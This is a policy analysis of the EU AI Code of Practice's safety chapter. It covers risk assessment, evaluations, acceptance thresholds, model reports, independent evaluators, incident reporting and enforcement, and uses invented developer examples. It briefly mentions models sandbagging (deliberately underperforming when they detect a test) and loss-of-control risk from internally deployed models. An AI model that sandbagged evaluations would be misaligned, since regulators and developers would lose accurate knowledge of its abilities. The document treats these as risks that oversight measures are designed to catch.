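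*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes this structure as a compromise between people who wanted to focus on extreme dangers and people who wanted equal attention to other harms, such as violations of fundamental rights. The compromise favours the first group. Fundamental rights barely appear among the four compulsory risks, and a developer can use the legal definition of systemic risk to exclude much of the rest. For example, it might argue that weaker models also discriminate against job applicants, so this harm is not specific to the most advanced ones. That may be true, but the developer needs to provide evidence. A developer that rejects a dozen further risks in one sentence each has probably not examined them carefully.

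For each risk it identifies, the developer writes scenarios describing how the harm could occur. In the example, a criminal group without expert programmers might use the model to find a flaw in hospital software, write a program that exploits it and demand a ransom. The Code lets the developer decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. To design its tests, however, the developer needs to know who the attackers are, what they can already do and which steps the model makes easier, so a scenario such as "criminals misuse the model" is too vague to use.

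### Testing the model and estimating the risk

Commitment 3 covers the analysis of each risk. It starts with *model-independent information*, which is evidence from sources other than the model. For the hacking model, this could include records of past attacks, interviews with security experts and a survey of what rival models can do. The developer chooses the sources and how deeply to search, but it must use the results when designing its tests.

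Developers next run *model evaluations*, which test the model itself. These must be at least "state of the art", which the drafters defined as going beyond the best practice that developers already accept, so the requirement should become stricter as the science improves. Developers must include open-ended testing to discover behaviour they did not expect. The Code also lists possible methods, such as question sets, red teaming and studies of how much a model helps people with a task, but requires none of them.

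Under Appendix 3, evaluation results must be accurate within the test setting, be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside it, and be reproducible by other researchers. Testers must also bring out the model's full abilities, which is called *elicitation*, at least as well as the people who might misuse the model, and with tools like those its real users will have. They also need to reduce the chance that the model *sandbags*, meaning that it performs badly on purpose because it has detected a test. The appendix's rule of thumb is that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Where appropriate, testers should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

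The multiple-choice test in the earlier example of two states would probably not satisfy these rules, because the company ran it with the safeguards on and criminals might find a way around them. In the new example, suppose the model breaks into 6 of the 20 simulated networks in a quick test. When testers give it better software tools and more time, as a serious attacker would, it breaks into 9. A company that reported only the quick test would underestimate what the model can do.

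Even the better result, 9 successes on 20 networks, is uncertain. If we treat the networks as independent trials, the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 66%, so the model's true success rate on networks of this kind could plausibly be well below or well above the 50% at which the tier begins. The Code mentions sufficiently large samples as one way to show that a result is sound, but it sets no minimum. A report with a single score, no margin of error and no description of the tools would be hard to defend under Appendix 3.

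Scoring choices also affect the result. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model has been trained to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal during a test could mean that it will not help or that it cannot. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which errs on the side of overestimating the model's abilities. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, refuses 30 and fails 30, it scores 70% by OpenAI's rule but 40% if refusals count as failures. Two regulators who each saw only one of these percentages would think they described very different models. Either rule could be acceptable under the Code if the developer justified it, and the developer would have to tell the AI Office how it scored the test.

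The developer must still connect test results to real-world harm, which it does through *risk modelling*. It traces the paths from the model's abilities to the harm in its scenarios, then estimates how probable and severe that harm is. AI Frontiers regarded both steps as a major advance, because most companies had until then only compared test scores with capability thresholds.

In the example, the developer might expect 50 criminal groups to attempt four serious attacks each per year, or 200 in total. If the model raises their success rate from 1% to 3%, there will be four more successful attacks a year. At an average of €20 million each, the additional damage is €80 million a year. If only ten groups are active, the same calculation gives €16 million. The estimate depends heavily on the number of active groups, which developers can't learn by testing the model and experts could reasonably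 disagree about.

The developer does not have to calculate a figure like this. Under Measure 3.4, it may express its estimates as "a risk score, risk matrix, probability distribution, or in other adequate formats". They can be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The drafters gave three examples:

- a score in words, such as "moderate" or "critical";
- a matrix in words that combines a probability with an impact, such as "unlikely" and "high";
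- a matrix in numbers that combines a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

So one developer can follow the measure by reporting a 10% to 20% chance of €50 million to €100 million in damage, while another can follow it by reporting a "moderate" risk from a similar model. This flexibility is understandable for a risk such as loss of control, where there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. But a word like "moderate" has no fixed meaning across companies, and the Code does not provide a scale. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists quantitative risk indicators among the Code's requirements, which overstates the Code's requirements for these estimates. The paper is more convincing when it argues that the Code gives too little practical guidance on turning its requirements into a working system.

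A weak risk estimate is easiest to recognise when new evidence does not change it. If a new model breaks into twice as many networks as the old one and the developer still rates the risk "moderate", the developer should be able to explain which other step towards harm has become less likely.

After release, developers must continue the analysis by monitoring how people use the model, through means such as user feedback, reports of software flaws and studies by outside researchers. They must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and may normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. The Code does not specify how many evaluators are adequate, but a developer that invited applications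 and approved none would not be providing the access the measure is meant to secure.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The developer now compares its findings with the acceptance criteria in its framework. For the four compulsory risks, it must have defined measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The developer must also judge whether the *overall* risk is acceptable, but the Code has no rule for combining, say, a moderate risk of cyberattacks with a moderate risk of manipulation.

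Under Measure 4.1, signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk. They must "describe and justify" in their frameworks "how they will determine whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". They define the tiers, decide what happens when a model reaches one and explain why this keeps the risk acceptable. The Code does not set a number of deaths, an amount of damage or a test score at which every developer has to stop.

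The developer also has to leave a *safety margin* in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the assessment missed something, or people find ways around the safeguards. The margin has to suit the risk, but the developer chooses its size. In the example, the developer knows that users later got its previous model to break into two more simulated networks than its own testers had. It therefore lowers the threshold for the higher tier from ten networks to eight. The developer then has to apply the stricter safeguards to a model that breaks into nine networks, which would have passed without the margin.

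A developer can easily write a threshold that never has any effect. For example, it could define its top tier as the ability to shut down a whole country's power grid unaided, and require nothing more across a wide range of capabilities below that. A tier such as "significant cyber capabilities" is too vague for anyone to tell when a model has reached it. The AI Office can check for both problems by asking which test result would have changed the developer's decision.

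### Should developers choose their own limits?

Critics object that developers in effect grade themselves against standards they wrote. Developers stand to gain money and market share from a release, while the people who would suffer from an attack have no part in the decision. AI Frontiers gives an example from another industry, where the regulator sets the standard. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic aircraft failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. A manufacturer may dispute whether its design meets that limit, but it cannot choose a different one.

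The problem goes beyond the Code. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major regulatory framework has defined acceptable AI risk in measurable terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence, notes that companies' safety frameworks usually lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds.

Companies normally use capability thresholds instead, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains, and the Code builds on this practice. A capability threshold describes what a model can do but doesn't specify how much harm the developer is willing to risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework 7% for setting a risk tolerance because its developer promised to keep risks below "acceptable levels" without defining them. The paper recommends that companies state the maximum risk they will accept in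 each area, preferably as a probability and a severity.

The Code comes close to this but does not require it. Under Commitment 3, a developer must estimate probability and severity and take the estimates into account when it decides. But it can define its risk tiers by capabilities alone, so the developer in the example could estimate an extra €80 million of damage a year and release the model without having stated how much damage would be too much.

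Supporters of the Code reply that it limits developers' discretion, since they have to fix their criteria in advance, justify them, and face questions from the AI Office. CSET considers it critical that the criteria come first, because companies cannot then adjust their tolerance to suit a deployment decision. AI Frontiers adds that regulators would find it hard to set thresholds for every risk while the methods for managing them are still so immature. This argument is serious because nobody has a record for advanced AI models comparable to the long records of flights and accidents that aviation authorities can use. A premature limit could be far too strict or far too lax, and companies might treat it as permission to do anything below it.

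But the rule on timing is weaker than CSET suggests. The developer can approve its framework as late as two weeks before release, when it may already know most of the test results. It can also update the framework later, and no measure requires a waiting period before a new criterion takes effect. If a model breaks into nine networks, the developer could raise the threshold from 10 to 15 and then release the model. It would have to record the change and the reasons in a changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five business days, which makes such a move visible and embarrassing but doesn't prevent it.

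Martino Lena points out that the Code's requirement to justify the criteria also leaves room for discretion over what counts as an adequate justification and how much justification a developer has to give. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of all the points in a model's life at which developers make such judgements. Developers would have to record each decision and the principle behind it. The AI Office could then see which companies regularly differ from the others, without having to impose a single answer.

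The AI Office does have the legal means to object. The Code's objectives, reproduced in Zacherl's unofficial online edition, *Code of Practice* (2025), state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrections. It can probably challenge a missing test or an inconsistent argument more easily than a careful argument for a high risk tolerance, because it has no official limit to compare with the developer's. The Commission has promised to review the Code at least every two years and could use a review to require an explicit maximum for each of the four risks.

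### Adding safeguards and assessing again

Under Measure 4.2, a developer may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. It must also act if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable. Possible responses include delaying the release, limiting who can use the model, and withdrawing or recalling one already on the market. The developer adds safeguards and then identifies, analyses and judges the risks again.

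With the margin included, the hacking model has reached the higher tier. The developer must now apply the safeguards that its framework requires at that tier, although reaching it does not automatically prevent release. The developer trains the model to refuse requests to attack other people's networks, watches accounts for signs of misuse, and allows only vetted security firms to use the strongest features. Commitment 5 lists these safeguards among its examples and leaves the choice to the developer. The safeguards must withstand people who try to defeat them, so the developer hires testers to pose as criminals. This time, the testers can use the model to break into only two of the 20 networks.

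The new result describes the model with its safeguards, so it does not replace the earlier nine. If someone stole the model's *weights* (its parameters), they could remove the safeguards and use its full capability. Commitment 6 covers this danger, and its requirements are more specific than those on acceptable risk. At a minimum, developers have to plan for insiders and for a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. Appendix 4 lists measures such as encrypting stored weights with at least 256-bit security, but a company can substitute others that achieve the same purpose. It does not have to protect a model in this way if anyone can already download a more capable one.

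In the second round of testing, a developer might reuse the attacks it had in mind when it designed the safeguards. Good results would then be poor evidence that the safeguards can withstand new attacks. Appendix 3.3 therefore calls for tests under adversarial pressure, and for more thorough ones where the decision to release depends heavily on a particular safeguard.

The cycle misses part of the danger because, as AI Frontiers points out, the AI Act does not cover a model used only for a company's own research. This is a serious gap in addressing loss of control, since a developer may give an unreleased model wide access to the company's computers.

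### Reporting to the AI Office

The developer describes the whole assessment in a *Model Report*, which it must normally give the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it believes the developer is acting in good faith, but the developer must still submit an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. The AI Office receives the full text, except for passages that national security law requires the developer to remove.

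The main part of the report is a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable. The developer also has to describe the conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. For the hacking model, these might include a public method for switching off its refusals. The report must contain:

- every test result that matters for understanding the risks, with a description of the tasks, the scoring and the effort to bring out the model's abilities;
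- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the estimated risks, and a comparison of the risk with safeguards and with the model's full abilities;
- the safeguards and their known limitations;
- a description of how the developer plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The random samples may be especially useful because they can show why a model failed. For example, a reader might find that a model with a reassuringly low score of 30% failed because a software tool had crashed. The AI Office can ask for more samples if five are not enough. Smaller companies may provide less detail.

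A developer must update the report when it has reason to think the report's justification no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months unless an exception applies, such as when a better model will replace the old one within a month. A report that mostly describes the company's commitment to safety in general terms, with few results and no conditions that could prove it wrong, would not satisfy the Code's text or its purpose.

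### Independent evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires qualified external evaluators to test the model in addition to the developer's own tests, with adequate access, information and time. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk in question and experience of testing models, and must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or managerially. The Model Report includes any reports they have written, and the developer must explain its choice of evaluators.

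A developer does not need external evaluation for a risk in two cases. The first is when it judges the model to be similarly safe to an existing one, under a rule that also reduces several other duties. The second is when it looks for qualified evaluators early enough, for instance by keeping a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it can still release the model.

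This second exception is reasonable in a field with few experts, but a company could abuse it. It might announce the call shortly before launch, offer too little money or set unusual conditions. The appendix does not specify a fee or how long before release the search must begin. A record of who applied and why the company rejected them would help the AI Office tell a real shortage from a halfhearted search.

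Independence is also hard to judge when evaluators depend on contracts from the companies whose models they test. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, and some suggested changes to the criteria for financial and managerial independence. A common scoring system would reduce the developer's discretion in deciding who is qualified, but evaluators could still use different tests.

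### Serious incidents and public summaries

If a model contributes to serious harm, or the developer has good reason to suspect that it did, Commitment 9 sets deadlines that depend on the type of harm.

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
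| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer provides updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyze the causes and include the model's relevant inputs and outputs. These rules are among the clearest in the Code, and developers can extend the deadlines only in exceptional circumstances.

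The period begins when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A company that made little effort to find out could therefore report late without missing a deadline. To prevent this, Measure 9.1 requires developers to check sources such as police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users how to report problems. If journalists repeatedly discovered incidents before the developer did, that would suggest the developer was not checking carefully enough.

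The public sees much less than the AI Office. Under Commitment 10, developers publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make safeguards less effective. CSET concluded that this limited disclosure significantly reduces public scrutiny. Its reading is more accurate than that of AI Frontiers, which presented the summaries as an unconditional requirement. If a company decides that a summary is unnecessary, outsiders will find this hard to dispute because they cannot read the full report. Developers must also keep more detailed records for at least ten years after release, in case the AI Office asks for them.

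### The shorter route for similar models

Companies often release several versions of a model together. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and it applies similar safeguards to the other two, it can concentrate most of its effort on Opus. Appendix 2 of the Code allows this under a rule for *similarly safe or safer models*.

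The developer first needs a *safe reference model*. This must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have gone through a full assessment, with a Model Report that the AI Office has received. The developer must know it well enough to make the comparison and have no good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

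- The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on short tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may ignore a small increase that does not materially raise the risk.
- There are no known differences between the models, for instance in their safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

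A model that qualifies does not need external evaluators for that risk, either before or after release. The developer may also be exempt from the six-monthly update and the public summaries, but must still explain in the Model Report why the model qualifies. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

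The route saves unnecessary work when a developer releases a smaller or weaker version of a model it has already tested thoroughly. It is riskier when the new model is slightly better, because short tests may miss a new ability and small increases can add up. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that when companies measure risk against shifting baselines, the absolute level can rise without anyone noticing. Suppose a developer fully assesses one model and then releases five more, each scoring two points higher than the last. The fifth scores ten points above the assessed model, although no single increase looked important.

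The Code does not clearly settle whether a model that took the shorter route can serve as the reference for the next one. A reference model must have completed the full assessment unless it was on the market before July 2025, and a model that skipped parts of it arguably does not qualify. On this reading, all five models would have to stay close to the one the developer fully tested, and at some point the increase would be too large to ignore. A developer that compared each model only with its immediate predecessor would be relying on the weaker reading, and the AI Office could see this from the reference model named in the report.

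## What each instrument reveals about the same model

In this invented example, a developer called Alder has signed the Code, takes part in the Hiroshima framework, and has trained a model that criminals might find useful. To test the model, Alder asks 60 people with no hacking experience to break into a simulated company network and shut it down, which takes 12 steps. Half of them use the model with its safeguards off and complete seven steps on average. The others have only a search engine and complete three on average. Alder concludes that the model could help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack.

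Alder then estimates the chance of a severe harm, which it defines as an attack in which a novice uses the model and causes at least €500 million in damage. With the safeguards on, it expects 40 serious attempts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing that much damage. This gives a central estimate of about 0.4% a year. Both inputs are uncertain, so Alder also gives a range, from 0.1% (20 attempts, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance) to 1.2% (60 attempts, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance). Its acceptance criterion is a central estimate below 0.5%, so it releases the model.

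### Three documents about one model

The AI Office gets the fullest account, in the Model Report. The Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires Alder to include both groups' results, a description of the tasks, and samples of the model's output. Alder also has to explain its estimate, its assumptions about how people will use the model, and how it decided to release the model. An official who thinks 100 attempts a year is more realistic than 40 can redo the calculation and get 1%.

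Other parts of the report would interest Alder's competitors, and few companies would put them all in writing if they expected rivals to read them. They include a general description of the model's architecture and training data, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation), and the techniques Alder plans to use over the next six months. Alder must also describe anything about the model that materially changes the wider risks of AI, such as a new technique that makes it much easier to spread training across many sites.

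If Alder has to publish a summary, it gives only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. It might write that the model makes inexperienced people noticeably better at some steps of a cyberattack, that it has trained the model to refuse such requests and monitors accounts for misuse, and that it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Alder could include the 0.4% figure, but the Code does not require it in the summary, and Alder may worry about headlines on a 1.2% chance of a €500 million attack. Without the figure, readers cannot redo the calculation with 100 attempts.

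The Hiroshima report is mainly about Alder as a company, and a reader might not learn from it that this particular model exists. In version 2.0, Alder can tick boxes to show that it uses internal and external red teams and has extra safety measures for models with dangerous cyber capabilities. It can name its hacking test in the field for metrics without giving the score. Under Question 1A, on thresholds for unreasonable risk, it could state its 0.5% limit, but a general description of how it makes decisions would also be enough.

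Alder could also refer readers to its other publications. The first version of the form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had a question on whether a company's public documentation includes evaluation results, red-teaming results and significant limitations. A good answer with working links would help readers find what Alder has published, but it would add no new evidence about the model.

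If Alder files its report in June and releases the model in August, the report may not reflect the new tests until the following June. Under the version 2.0 pilot rules, the OECD could request an additional submission before then and remove a company that did not respond in time. The additional submission could bring the report up to date, but it would still answer the same general questions.

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has published a guide that collects common elements and best practices from reports submitted under the framework's first version. It can show companies new to the framework, especially small firms unsure where to start, what a good answer looks like. The guide may also make reports more alike even if companies' tests still differ, so similar wording in later reports is not good evidence of a shared method.

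### The same estimate, two decisions

Suppose another developer, Birch, has an identical model, runs the same tests and gets the same estimate and range. Birch releases a model only if the upper end of the range is below 1%. Here the upper end is 1.2%, so Birch holds its model back while Alder's goes on sale. The companies made opposite decisions even though both identified the risk, tested the model, estimated the chance of harm and applied a rule they had fixed in advance.

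Birch's rule is stricter for this model, but not for every model. Birch would release a model with a central estimate of 0.6% and a range of 0.4% to 0.9%, while Alder would not. Alder limits the risk it considers most likely, and Birch limits the risk it would face if its assumptions proved too optimistic. To judge which company is more cautious, a regulator would need to know how uncertain their estimates usually are.

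Birch can also get below its limit without making the model any safer. If further research showed that the chance per attempt was at most 1 in 7,000, the upper end would fall to about 0.9%, even with 60 attempts. Better evidence would justify that drop. But Birch could lower the upper end by a similar amount just by calculating a narrower range, such as one meant to contain the true value 80% of the time instead of 95%. A limit on the upper end is therefore clear only if everyone calculates the range in the same way.

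The AI Office could object that Alder's safety margin is too small, since the margin must allow for uncertainty in the assessment. Alder's central estimate is only 0.1 percentage points below its limit, but the true risk could be three times the estimate. Alder might answer that it considers any risk up to 1% acceptable and set the limit at 0.5% to leave a margin. The Code does not specify how large the margin must be, so whether this one is sufficient is a matter of judgement.

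The Code does not require probabilities like these. Alder and Birch could both have described the risk as "moderate", with Alder accepting moderate risks and Birch not. An official comparing the two reports would then find it harder to tell whether the companies disagreed about how large the risk was or only about how much to accept. The percentages show that they disagree only about the limit.

### What a regulator outside the EU could learn

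Alder also sells its model in a country outside the EU, where the regulator wants to know how dangerous the model is. The Model Report would answer many of its questions, but the EU AI Act does not entitle the regulator to a copy. Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information that it obtains in applying the Act. The Code confirms that this protection covers what signatories send to the AI Office.

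The same article contains an exception for foreign regulators. The Commission and the member states may share confidential information with them if three conditions are met:

- The exchange is necessary.
- It is in line with the relevant provisions of international and trade agreements.
- The foreign regulator is covered by an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

Even then, the Commission does not have to share the report. The exception also applies only to "regulatory authorities", which could exclude some of the foreign bodies best able to understand the report. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, for example, tests advanced models but, as the chairs who drafted the Code pointed out, has no regulation to enforce.

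Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the AI Act for not distinguishing between public disclosure and confidential disclosure to regulators. Publication can help competitors copy a system, whereas authorities that receive information in confidence have a legal duty to protect it. The criticism applies less to the Code, because signatories send the AI Office a full report and publish at most a summary. But a foreign regulator without a confidentiality arrangement gets no more from the AI Office than the public does, even though it may be able to keep Alder's secrets. The confidentiality rules seem to have been written mainly with European authorities in mind. The European Commission's *Recital 167* gives their aim as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities at Union and national level.

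The foreign regulator's best option may be to ask Alder. Article 78 restricts what officials do with Alder's information, but Alder can still give its report to another government. The Code allows a signatory to submit a Model Report through a public link. The Code's text is also public, so the regulator knows which documents exist and can request specific ones, such as the test results and the comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. The law of the regulator's country determines whether Alder has to comply. Outside evaluators may be another source, since the Code lets them control the publication of their findings, within the limits of their confidentiality agreements.

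Without Alder's help, the regulator has to rely on what is public. From the summary, it could learn that Alder found some increase in novices' abilities and what kinds of safeguards it added. From the Hiroshima report, it might learn who approves releases, whether Alder has a limit for severe risks, and whether a national AI safety institute took part in its red teaming. This could help the regulator prepare for a meeting with the company. But neither document has to contain the seven steps, the 0.4% or the range, so the regulator could not check Alder's decision or compare the model with another company's.

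It would probably learn even less about Birch's model. Signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report only for models they place on the market, so Birch has no report to summarise. A regulator that relied on published summaries would miss the cases in which a company found a risk too high, which would be especially useful for working out how much risk developers will accept.

The combined risk from several companies is also hard to judge from public documents. If ten developers each released a model with an independent 0.4% annual chance of causing a severe attack, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 3.9% a year. The real figure could be lower, because the same criminals might choose between the ten models. The AI Office could at least use ten detailed Model Reports to check whether the companies were counting the same attackers, which a regulator with only ten summaries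 could not do.

### How much of the questionnaire EU evidence can answer

Alder could reuse some of the material it has to prepare for the AI Office in its Hiroshima report. In June 2026, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 of the form with the AI Act and the Code of Practice. Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter report in the OECD article *Bridging frameworks* that 80% of the questions refer to requirements that the EU rules cover, "with 58% of these having strong or partial alignment". The article expresses their own views and not necessarily the OECD's.

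The natural reading is that the 58% is a share of the 80%, which would mean that about 46% of all questions align strongly or partly. The percentages would fit a total of 30 questions, with 24 on matters that the EU rules cover and 14 of those aligned. But the form has 31 numbered questions, and 18 out of 31 is also 58%, so CeSIA may have counted the questions differently or calculated the 58% from the whole form. On either reading, the figure includes partial matches, so the share of questions that a company could answer fully from its EU documents is probably lower.

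The mapping measures how much of the questionnaire a company can answer with evidence prepared for the EU, not how much of the Code the questionnaire captures. For example, the Model Report contains everything needed to answer a question about whether Alder uses outside red teams, but answering "yes" gives readers almost none of the report's content.

Measuring the overlap in the other direction would require checking, for each of the Code's measures, how much of the required information a completed Hiroshima form contains. The overlap would almost certainly be lower for the parts on test results and risk estimates. CeSIA also compared the form with the AI Act and the Code of Practice as a whole, so some of the matches may concern copyright or the labelling of AI-generated content, which have little to do with severe risk.

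Ségerie and Salter argue that Hiroshima reporting complements compliance with EU law because the Hiroshima framework is voluntary and public. They do not claim that a report could replace compliance. A signatory can reuse its evidence, make its practices visible internationally, compare them with those of its peers, and show its commitment to a wider audience. The European Commission's web post *Why your organisation should learn about HAIP* makes a similar case to European organisations, presenting the reports as a way to learn from others and to demonstrate good governance beyond what the law requires.

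A company like Alder would save only a little effort, since it would need just a few hours to complete the form anyway. The argument about audiences is stronger, because the foreign regulator and Alder's customers can read the Hiroshima report at once, without a confidentiality arrangement. Companies that the Code does not cover can also use the framework. For example, a bank that builds Alder's model into its own software can report on how it controls the model there.

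For severe risk, however, the two instruments would complement each other much better if developers moved more of their evidence into the public report. Alder could use the free-text fields to publish its central estimate, its range and its 0.5% limit, while leaving out details that would help an attacker. Regulators in any country could then see how Alder reached its decision and ask Birch for the same figures. The Hiroshima framework allows this, but companies have rarely given figures in their reports so far.

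### The four-part test applied to each text

A common method could have four shared elements. The Code specifies two of them and part of a third, while the Hiroshima framework specifies only part of one.

| What people would have to share | Hiroshima framework | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | No. Companies classify risks in their own way, and the form mentions cyberattacks and weapons only as examples. | Yes, for the four compulsory risks. Developers identify any others themselves. |
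| Procedure | In part. Companies describe how they test, approve and monitor their systems, but the form does not prescribe the steps. | Yes. Developers identify, analyse and judge the risks before release, and repeat the cycle when needed. |
| Measurement | No. Companies can name a metric without giving a result. | In part. Tests must meet quality rules and the AI Office sees the results, but there are no common tests and no common scale for risk. |
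| Threshold of acceptable risk | No. Companies describe their own thresholds or decision criteria. | No. Each developer sets and justifies its own acceptance criteria. |

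## Who has signed the Code and how the EU enforces it

Other governments have little reason to copy the Code unless developers follow it in Europe and the AI Office can tell when they don't. Most of the large American developers have signed, and since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the law behind the Code. By early December, the office had sent companies several rounds of questions but had not opened formal proceedings against any.

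### The signatories

In September 2026, the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

| Type of company | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Large developers of general-purpose models | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and, for the safety chapter only, xAI (United States); Mistral AI (France) |
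| Suppliers of AI to businesses | IBM, ServiceNow and WRITER (United States); Almawave and Domyn (Italy); Aleph Alpha (Germany); Cohere (Canada) |
| Developers of image models | Black Forest Labs (Germany); Bria AI (Israel) |
| Developers of smaller or open language models | LINAGORA and Pleias (France); Fastweb (Italy) |
| Other small companies | AI Studio Delta, Dweve, Open Hippo |

The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so for many of these companies signing it probably has no practical effect. The seven companies in the first row matter most for judging whether the chapter works. None of the Japanese companies that have reported under the Hiroshima framework has signed, nor have large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

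The list also seems to have become shorter. In February 2026, *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an edition of a daily newsletter on EU digital rules, reported 29 signatories. Some companies may have withdrawn, which the European Commission allows at any time, and others may have turned out not to provide a general-purpose model. The large American developers are still signatories.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint has some merit, since the drafters added forecasts of risk tiers and free access for independent evaluators, neither of which Article 55 mentions. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because Meta has to satisfy Article 55 anyway and has turned down the one route that the Commission has declared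 adequate. Meta could reply that terms such as "state of the art" leave signatories unsure what they have promised.

xAI objected mainly to the copyright rules, which it called overreach. For severe risks, it has made the same commitments as OpenAI and Google. It has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on copyright and transparency.

### Complying without signing

A company that does not sign the Code must use "other appropriate methods" to show that it complies with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). These methods need not include everything in the Code.

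A company that hasn't signed the Code can choose not to forecast when its models will reach a higher risk tier, because Article 55 does not require a forecast. But it must still assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the AI Office could reasonably ask how it would notice in time that its next model needed stronger safeguards. The company might answer that it runs a full set of tests every month during training. Without such tests, it will find the question harder to answer than a signatory with a forecast would.

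Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in their dealings with the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Taken literally, this goes further than the law, which requires companies to comply with the Act, not the chapters. But if officials compare every company's practices with the Code, the distinction may not help Meta much.

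Non-signatories avoid the Code's automatic reporting because they have not promised to send a Model Report when they release a model. The AI Office may therefore have to know what to ask for and when, which makes supervision slower for the companies that have committed to the least.

### The Signatory Taskforce

Companies that sign the Code can join the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office set up in February 2026 and chairs. The taskforce is meant to help signatories apply the Code consistently. In March it discussed joint forecasts of risk tiers and harmful manipulation. Companies would benefit from measuring the same things on both subjects.

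Developers define their own tiers, so a joint forecast is useful only if they first agree on at least one tier and test for it the same way.

Harmful manipulation is difficult for a different reason. It is much harder to measure whether a model could distort the beliefs of a large population than to see whether it has broken into a network. A company might count how many people change their minds after one conversation, or how many still hold the new view a month later. If signatories agreed on a measure early, they would not have to reconcile incompatible tests later.

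The Taskforce is therefore the most promising place to develop the shared measurements that the Code lacks. So far, its members seem to have held discussions but not produced common tests. At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how data on the use of released models can complement tests before release, according to *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. CADE does not report that the members agreed on a test or a tier.

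The same meeting dealt with *marginal-risk clauses*, which appear in some safety frameworks and let a developer accept more risk than it otherwise would because a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe model. Suppose a developer normally accepts a 0.5% annual chance of a severe attack, but its new model has a 1% chance. If a rival's equally dangerous model is already on sale, the developer can argue that its own release adds little risk because criminals would otherwise use the rival's. The argument may be correct for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company sets the limit for all of them.

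The AI Office told signatories they should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This guidance at least discourages one way of raising the limit on acceptable risk. It would be firmer if the AI Office also explained what counts as exceptional, since developers in a close race could easily consider their normal situation exceptional.

### Enforcement powers

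Officials may demand documents, evaluate models and require changes. They may also question a company's staff, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). In serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A recall would be less effective for a model with freely downloadable weights, because the developer could stop distributing it but could not delete copies that other people already have.

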